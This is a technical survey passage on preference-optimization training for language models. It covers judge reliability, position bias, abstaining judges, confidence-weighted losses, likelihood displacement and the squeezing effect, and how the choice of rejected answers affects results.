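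Candidate A in the invented example, which has the highest judge score and a low log-probability, could be such a case, and so could some of CRPO's chosen answers. But an answer that is improbable under the policy may still resemble the judge's training data, for example if the judge is a reward model trained on many other models' answers. Rashidinejad and Tian's results concern the coverage of the training data, not the policy's log-probability. So the policy's probability is only a rough guide to where the judge is likely to make mistakes.

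Their own remedy changes the training by combining a loss that relies less on poorly covered answers with labels that shift as it proceeds, so that untrustworthy pairs gradually lose influence. The method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard.

### A second judge

A second judge can help settle a disagreement. In the first example, the original judge had a 73% chance of being right. If all errors are independent, that chance rises to 91% when a second judge with 80% accuracy agrees with the original judge, and falls to 40% when the second judge agrees with the model.

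Real judges are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where the last symbol is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. On RewardBench, which consists of preference pairs, the correlation was 0.44 and the judges were worth 2.0 votes. Even when all nine agreed on a sentence task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. With a correlation of 0.44 between the two judges in the example, a second judge's support would raise the chance from 73% to only 81%.

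Choosing a judge from another family may help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families on a product-labelling task. Kohli found a smaller difference, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel, but identifying that judge requires reliable labels. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every individual judge, and Yeh and Li's vote of six reward models improved all four of their datasets. Correlated votes are still useful, but nine of them provide less evidence than nine independent votes.

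A developer who can't get a second opinion on every pair has to choose which ones to check. Landesberg found that checking the pairs with the narrowest judge margins was hardly better than checking prompts at random. Asking the judge for a range around each score, and checking the prompts with the widest ranges, captured 26% of the possible benefit when the budget covered a quarter of the prompts.

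### Judging in both orders

Judges that compare two answers directly can be influenced by which one comes first. Awuni and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts changed. Random uncertainty about quality can't explain this, because a judge that picks a given answer with probability *p* in either order changes its verdict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. Gemma changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs and Qwen on 42.1%.

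*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. That test gave the judge two identical answers and let it declare a tie, which may be easier than ignoring the order of two different answers. Judging in both orders, and calling a tie if the verdicts differed, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points. This was the only significant gain from swapping the order alone, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

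Swapping also does not remove other biases. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers with formatting such as headings and lists to plain text with the same content, while human raters only slightly preferred the formatted answers. A policy that usually writes plain text could disagree with such a judge on many pairs, and its choices could often be no worse than the judge's.

### Judges that abstain

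*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets a judge withhold its verdict when it is uncertain. The judge evaluates each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities that a given answer is better. If the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first but only 20% when it comes second, the average is 55%, so the pair counts as highly uncertain. Averaging also made the verdicts more accurate than judging in one order, usually by 1 or 2 points.

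SCOPE uses pairs with human labels to set how much uncertainty to accept. For a target error rate of 10%, it finds the loosest cut-off at which the number of correct verdicts is at least ten more than nine times the number of wrong ones. The extra ten are a safety margin for the next, unseen pair. If the labelled pairs and the new ones come from the same source, the expected error rate among accepted verdicts is at most 10%.

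The table gives the share of pairs that judges accepted at this target, and their error rates with and without abstaining:

| Judge and benchmark | Error on all pairs | Pairs accepted | Error on accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 26.9% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench | 24.5% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RewardBench | 24.3% | 59.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, RewardBench | 13.4% | 93.5% | 9.9% |

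SCOPE met the target in every case, but with the weakest judge this required discarding three-quarters of the MT-Bench pairs. The method also needs the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

The guarantee covers accepted pairs as a whole, not any subset that a developer picks afterwards. For example, if the judge is right on 90% of accepted pairs and the model is right on 60%, and their errors are independent, the judge will be wrong on 14% of the accepted pairs where they disagree. A developer who plans to train on disagreement pairs should therefore set the cut-off using human labels for those pairs. About 200 such labels are also enough to estimate how often that judge is right when it disagrees with that policy, to within roughly 6 percentage points either way.

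### Weighting by the judge's confidence

Afzali and colleagues keep every pair but give uncertain labels less influence. Their method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO), uses one of the small scoring models described earlier as its judge and multiplies the training loss on each pair by

$$C = 2\,\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - 0.5\big]$$

where *r* is the small model's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, *C* is the probability that the label is right minus the probability that it is wrong. A pair with equal scores has no weight, a judge margin of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a margin of 3 gives 0.91.

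The paper measures how often a separate reward model scores the trained model's answer higher than the answer from before preference training. CW-PO averaged about 69.1%, compared with 65.7% for an earlier method that used a small model's labels without weights. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of weighting, because the earlier method ranked answers by probability and so had less accurate labels. A fairer test compared weighting with filtering, which kept only the 30% of pairs with the widest margins, and used the same scoring model for both. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, weighting scored 72.0% on harmlessness data and filtering scored 70.6%. On helpfulness data, weighting scored 70.8% and filtering scored 58.7%. Each result comes from a single training run.

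CW-PO ignores the policy's log-probability, so a pair that the judge confidently mislabels keeps nearly its full weight. Bayes' rule could be used to account for the policy's preference as well. A label that is 80% likely to be right has a weight of 0.60. If an independent model with 60% accuracy disagrees with the label, the probability falls to 73% and the weight to 0.45, so the pair would keep about three-quarters of its influence instead of being dropped. Afzali and colleagues didn't test this version, and it would need reliable estimates of both accuracies.

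## What training on a disagreement pair does to the model

A correct label doesn't guarantee that a pair is good to train on. In the invented example, suppose the judge correctly scores A above C, but the policy is far more likely to write C. CRPO selects this pair because the policy's probabilities need correcting. Whether training corrects them depends on the loss and on which responses gain probability as C's falls.

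### The weight of a pair in the loss

The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where *z* is the model margin on implicit reward and σ(−*z*), the gate from GAP-DPO, sets the weight of the pair. At the first step *z* is 0, so, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* points out, every pair has a weight of one half. A and C, which the policy ranks badly wrong, count as much as B and D, which it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

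Losses without a reference model behave differently. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, list the weights for a dozen losses. CPO uses σ(−β*m*), where *m* is the gap between the two sequence log-probabilities. SimPO uses σ(γ − *m*′), where *m*′ is β times the gap in per-token log-probability and γ is a target margin. The table shows these factors for the six pairs at the first step, with β at 0.1 for CPO, and β at 2 and γ at 1 for SimPO:

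| Chosen and rejected | DPO | CPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| A and D | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| B and D | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| C and D | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

CPO gives A and C more than 30 times the weight of B and D, so a developer who trains with CPO or SimPO already gets some of the emphasis on misranked pairs that CRPO's selection adds to DPO.

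DPO's weights change during training according to how far the gap has moved, not whether the pair is now in the right order. Suppose β is 0.1 and training shrinks A's deficit to C from 24 to 4. Then *z* is 2 and the weight has fallen to 0.12, although the policy still gives C the higher probability. This helps explain why DPO corrected fewer than a tenth of wrongly ranked pairs in the experiments in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. The pairs furthest out of order need the largest change, but their weights become small long before their order is corrected.

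Equal weights at the start can still produce unequal updates, because the two gradients in the brackets can differ in size. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024) explain in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the push on the logits is the difference between the token in the answer and the model's prediction, so the logit of a token with probability *p* gets a push proportional to 1 − *p*. A typical token has a probability of 0.25 in A and 0.55 in C, so the pushes are about 0.75 and 0.45. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the push is only 0.01. An improbable chosen answer can therefore move the parameters a lot, even though its raw probability doesn't appear in DPO's weight. The same is true of an improbable rejected answer, which is the more dangerous case.

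### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so the loss can fall while both answers become less probable. If A's log-probability drops from −42 to −50 and C's drops from −18 to −40, the gap improves from −24 to −10. But the policy is now about 3,000 times less likely to write A, and the probability that A and C lost has gone to other answers.

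Several groups had noticed this by 2024. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named it likelihood displacement and reproduced it in a simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to output a single token indicating agreement or disagreement. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on one prompt. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. That was harmless, since other spellings of "yes" gained the most probability. But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

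The explanation lies in how a model represents tokens. It stores a vector for each one, and a token's logit grows as that vector lines up with the model's internal state. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the vectors were positions on a line, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, then choosing "No" over "Never" would give a difference of +1, which points towards "Yes". Training also raises the chosen token's logit directly, but this may be too weak to offset the move towards "Yes".

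In all six examples that Razin and colleagues highlight, the chosen token started with a probability of at least 0.65. The model already ranked these pairs correctly, so they are agreement pairs, and the experiment doesn't show what happens to a pair like A and C.

Razin and colleagues got more serious results in a larger experiment, in which they tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often using DPO. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge preferred refusals to compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. This happened even though all the answers were on-policy, meaning they were sampled from the model being trained.

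Razin and colleagues derived a score for finding the pairs responsible, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Here *H_w* is the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen answer, and *H_l* is the same sum for the rejected one. The score is high when the model represents the two answers similarly. Models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores differing between groups. The chosen answers' log-probability fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

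Edit distance did not predict displacement, so methods that prefer pairs with few differing tokens, such as DCRM and PCPO, are not necessarily risky. The risk depends on whether the model itself treats the two answers as alike, as it does with two refusals. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. A minimum judge margin might also have helped if the judge had scored answers on refusal alone, because two refusals would then have had nearly equal scores.

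### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland asked where the probability goes when training pushes an answer down. The calculation is easy for a model that chooses among four fixed answers. The table shows one gradient step of size 1 on the logits, applied first to the least probable answer and then, starting again, to the most probable one:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
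| Before | 80.0% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| After pushing down answer 4 | 89.0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| After pushing down answer 1 | 74.3% | 19.8% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

Pushing down answer 4 lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but answers 2 and 3 lose almost half of theirs, and answer 1 gains all the probability the others lose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable and the model is confident in another answer. Pushing down answer 1 raises the probability of every other answer.

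This favours disagreement pairs, at least at first. C is the policy's most probable candidate, so lowering its probability should leave more for A and B. Rejecting D, as best-against-worst selection does, is more likely to raise C's probability. Real training is more complicated, because it also raises the chosen answer's probability and works token by token.

Ren and Sutherland expected the effect to be worst with ready-made data, in which both answers may be improbable under the policy. They report that none of the answers they tracked, including those similar to the chosen one, became more probable during DPO. A later paper, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), notes that rejected answers become less and less probable as DPO continues, which strengthens the squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, attributes the problem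 to rejected answers that the model already separates easily, because DPO's weight doesn't shrink enough to cancel their effect. So rejecting C would be safe early on, but it could become harmful if training continued long enough.

The groups with low CHES scores show that displacement is avoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the opposite argument, that DPO must lower the chosen answers' probability on average because their average log-ratio to the reference model is the negative of a distance between the two models. That would be true if the chosen answers were random samples from the reference model, but a judge picked them for their quality.

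### When one answer drags the other along

Chen and colleagues give a more general condition. Let *g_w* and *g_l* be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, as in the analysis of GAP-DPO, and let *d_w* and *d_l* be the weights that the loss puts on them. For a small step, the log-probabilities change at the rates

$$\text{chosen: } d_w\|g_w\|^2 - d_l\langle g_w, g_l\rangle \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } d_w\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - d_l\|g_l\|^2$$

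The inner product of the two answers' gradients is usually positive, so raising or lowering one answer's probability tends to move the other's in the same direction. DPO weights the two gradients equally, so the chosen answer's probability falls whenever ⟨*g_w*, *g_l*⟩ − ‖*g_w*‖² is positive. This expression has the same form as the CHES score, but uses gradients instead of the model's internal states.

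Let *c* be the cosine similarity of the gradients and *q* the length of the rejected answer's gradient divided by the chosen one's. Training raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one if

$$c\,q \;<\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;<\; \frac{q}{c}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both answers become less probable, and above it both become more probable.

The band roughly indicates which pairs are at risk of displacement. Suppose gradient lengths are proportional to the pushes on the logits, about 0.75 for A, 0.45 for C and 0.86 for D. For C and D, which the policy ranks correctly, *q* is 1.9, and DPO makes both answers less probable if their cosine similarity is above 0.52. For A and C, *q* is 0.6, so the chosen answer can't become less probable, and both answers become *more* probable if the similarity is above 0.6. A's probability grows faster, but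 the policy also becomes more likely to write C, the mistake that the pair was meant to correct. This calculation ignores everything below the model's last layer, but it suggests that displacement is mainly a problem for pairs with improbable rejected answers, and that training on a disagreement pair can make the rejected answer more probable if the two answers are very similar.

Razin and colleagues found that the rejected answer was often the longer one in pairs with high CHES scores. When the lengths in a disagreement pair differ, sequence log-probability usually makes the rejected answer the shorter one, which also suggests a lower CHES score. Similarity is harder to predict. A model's representations of two translations of one sentence may be much more alike than those of two essays on one topic, so CRPO's pairs could be more exposed to likelihood displacement than disagreement pairs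 on open-ended prompts.

Chen and colleagues also propose reward calibration, a correction that rescales the two weights during training so that their ratio equals *q*, the middle of the band. On Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. SimPO scored 36.4 without any correction, so the method mostly corrected a DPO run that had gone wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B, it improved DPO by only 0.5 points. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and counters it with a training method that penalises such curvature.

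### Adding a supervised loss

A simpler and older remedy is to add a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

CRPO's training includes such a term. It adds λ to the chosen answer's weight and doesn't change the rejected answer's, so the ratio of chosen to rejected weight becomes 1 + λ/(βσ(−*z*)). With β at 0.1 and λ at 0.05, the ratio is 2 at the first step and 6 once the pair's DPO weight, σ(−*z*), has fallen to 0.1. The imitation term therefore makes up more of the chosen answer's weight as the model learns the pair, which is also when squeezing would get worse.

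In the refusal experiment, the supervised term stopped refusal rates from falling, but filtering by CHES raised them further. The term can also overshoot. Chen and colleagues found that CPO, which also includes a supervised term, often pushed the ratio to the top of the band or beyond, making both answers more probable. By the rough calculation above, A and C would be especially prone to this. The term still makes sense for a disagreement pair, because it keeps raising A's probability after DPO's own push has faded. But it doesn't explain CRPO's results by itself, since imitating the best candidate without a rejected answer barely improved ALMA-7B.

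### Wrong answers from smaller models

The squeezing effect implies that improbable answers make poor rejected answers. The experiments in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* seem to contradict this. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, first by imitating solutions from GPT-4o and then with DPO. The chosen answers were further GPT-4o solutions that had passed every test, and the rejected answers were programs that had failed at least one. Only the source of the rejected programs varied. The table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter model, with the rejected programs' per-token log-probability under the reference model:

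| Source of rejected programs | Per-token log-probability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of chosen answers only) | – | 60.9% |
| The model itself, after imitation training | −0.09 | 58.2% |
| The model itself, before imitation training | −0.23 | 59.6% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | −0.22 | 61.6% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | −0.29 | 62.6% |
| 0.5-billion-parameter model | −0.38 | 62.5% |

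Using the model's own failures as rejected answers was worse than using no rejected answers, while using failures from smaller models helped. The pattern was similar at the other sizes. Log-probability doesn't fully explain the difference, because the second and third sources have nearly the same log-probability but their results differ by two points.

A further test better isolated the effect of probability. Each source wrote eight candidate programs per prompt, and the rejected program was either a less probable or a more probable one. The two options passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. Rejecting the less probable program gave better results for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. But improbability alone did not help. When the rejected answers were gibberish of the same length, the model scored 60.9%, the same as with imitation and no rejected answers.

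One explanation is that a model's own failure often shares most of its code with a correct solution, so lowering the failure's probability also lowers the probability of the correct code in it. Another is that the gradients of random samples from the reference model cancel out on average, so rejecting those samples gives the model no consistent direction to move in. Failed programs aren't fully random samples, but the average gradient per token was only a little over half as large for the model's own failures as for the 0.5-billion-parameter model's failures.

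The conflict with the squeezing effect is also smaller than it looks, because the effect is most serious for text that the model would hardly ever write. These programs have a per-token log-probability of −0.38, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.68, so they are improbable only compared with the model's own. The best rejected answers may lie between a near miss and an answer like D, whose typical token has a probability of 0.14.

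These results count against CRPO's filter, which removes every rejected candidate that is clearly less probable than the chosen one. But the tests showed that every rejected program was wrong, whereas a probable translation that CRPO rejects may only be mediocre.

They are also a reason not to worry too much about displacement. In all six 14-billion-parameter runs that the paper tracked, including those that produced the best models, the chosen answers' average log-probability fell by 6.7 to 10.9. The size of the fall was almost uncorrelated with the improvement in accuracy. Much of the lost probability presumably went to other correct programs. Reward calibration didn't consistently improve accuracy in these experiments, even where it kept the log-probabilities of more chosen answers from falling.

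### Frequent mistakes and unfamiliar refusals

The most direct way to build a disagreement pair is to reject the mistake that a model makes most often. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, did this for factual questions. They used the true answer as the chosen one, sampled 16 answers from the model, and rejected the most frequent wrong answer. Across three models and three sets of questions, DPO on these pairs raised accuracy by only 1.0 point on average. Imitating the true answers gained 2.7 points, and reinforcement learning gained 10.1. (No method helped much on a fourth, very difficult set.)

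Yang and colleagues used DPO only as a baseline and didn't try other rejected answers, so the result doesn't show that frequent mistakes are a bad choice. Accuracy hardly rose even on the training questions. DPO may have widened the gaps without making the true answers the most likely, as we would expect from its fading weight.

The reinforcement learning results are more favorable to training on improbable answers. Questions whose true answer never appeared in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on these alone achieved 83% of the full gain. The model occasionally produced correct answers during training, and the algorithm reinforced them. An improbable correct answer can therefore be very informative, at least when the model has produced it.

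Training a model on answers it didn't write can harm it. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of teaching a 1.9-billion-parameter chatbot to refuse unsafe requests. The chosen answer was either a refusal written by a person or one the model wrote when instructed to. The human-written refusals were improbable under the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Training on its own refusals had neither effect. Li and colleagues attribute the harm to the low probability, but they give no figures, and their example suggests another cause. The human-written refusal is a stock reply that would fit any question, so a model that learns it could easily start to use it everywhere. The model's own refusal mentions computer viruses, the subject of the request.

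CRPO's chosen answers are less risky in this respect, because in its main experiments the policy wrote all of them.

### Weighting pairs instead of selecting them

A developer can also keep every pair and vary its influence. WPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, multiplies the DPO loss by a weight for each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,w(y_w)\,w(y_l)\,\log\sigma(z), \qquad w(y) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big)$$

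Without the correction for differences in confidence between prompts, A has a weight of 0.25, B 0.45, C 0.55 and D 0.14. B and C have the highest combined weight, 0.25, followed by A and C with 0.14. A and D, the pair that best-against-worst selection picks, come last with 0.03. WPO therefore gives less weight to the improbable chosen answers that CRPO selects for. If C is the rejected answer, choosing A instead of B nearly halves the pair's influence, even though the judge prefers A to B.

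The correction divides each token's probability by the value expected for a randomly sampled token, which makes the weights of typical on-policy answers more equal. An answer made up of unusually improbable tokens still gets a lower weight.

WPO's weights should also limit the squeezing effect. WPO recalculates them from the current policy, so a rejected answer loses influence as training makes it less probable. This may partly explain why WPO works despite its imperfect theory. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that WPO's weights would be a correct adjustment only if the original model had given every answer the same probability, yet WPO consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments.

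This protection requires only the rejected answer's weight. Zhou and colleagues also found that being on-policy matters more for rejected answers than for chosen ones. A version of WPO that weighted pairs by the rejected answer alone might therefore keep most of the benefit without reducing the weight of an answer like A.
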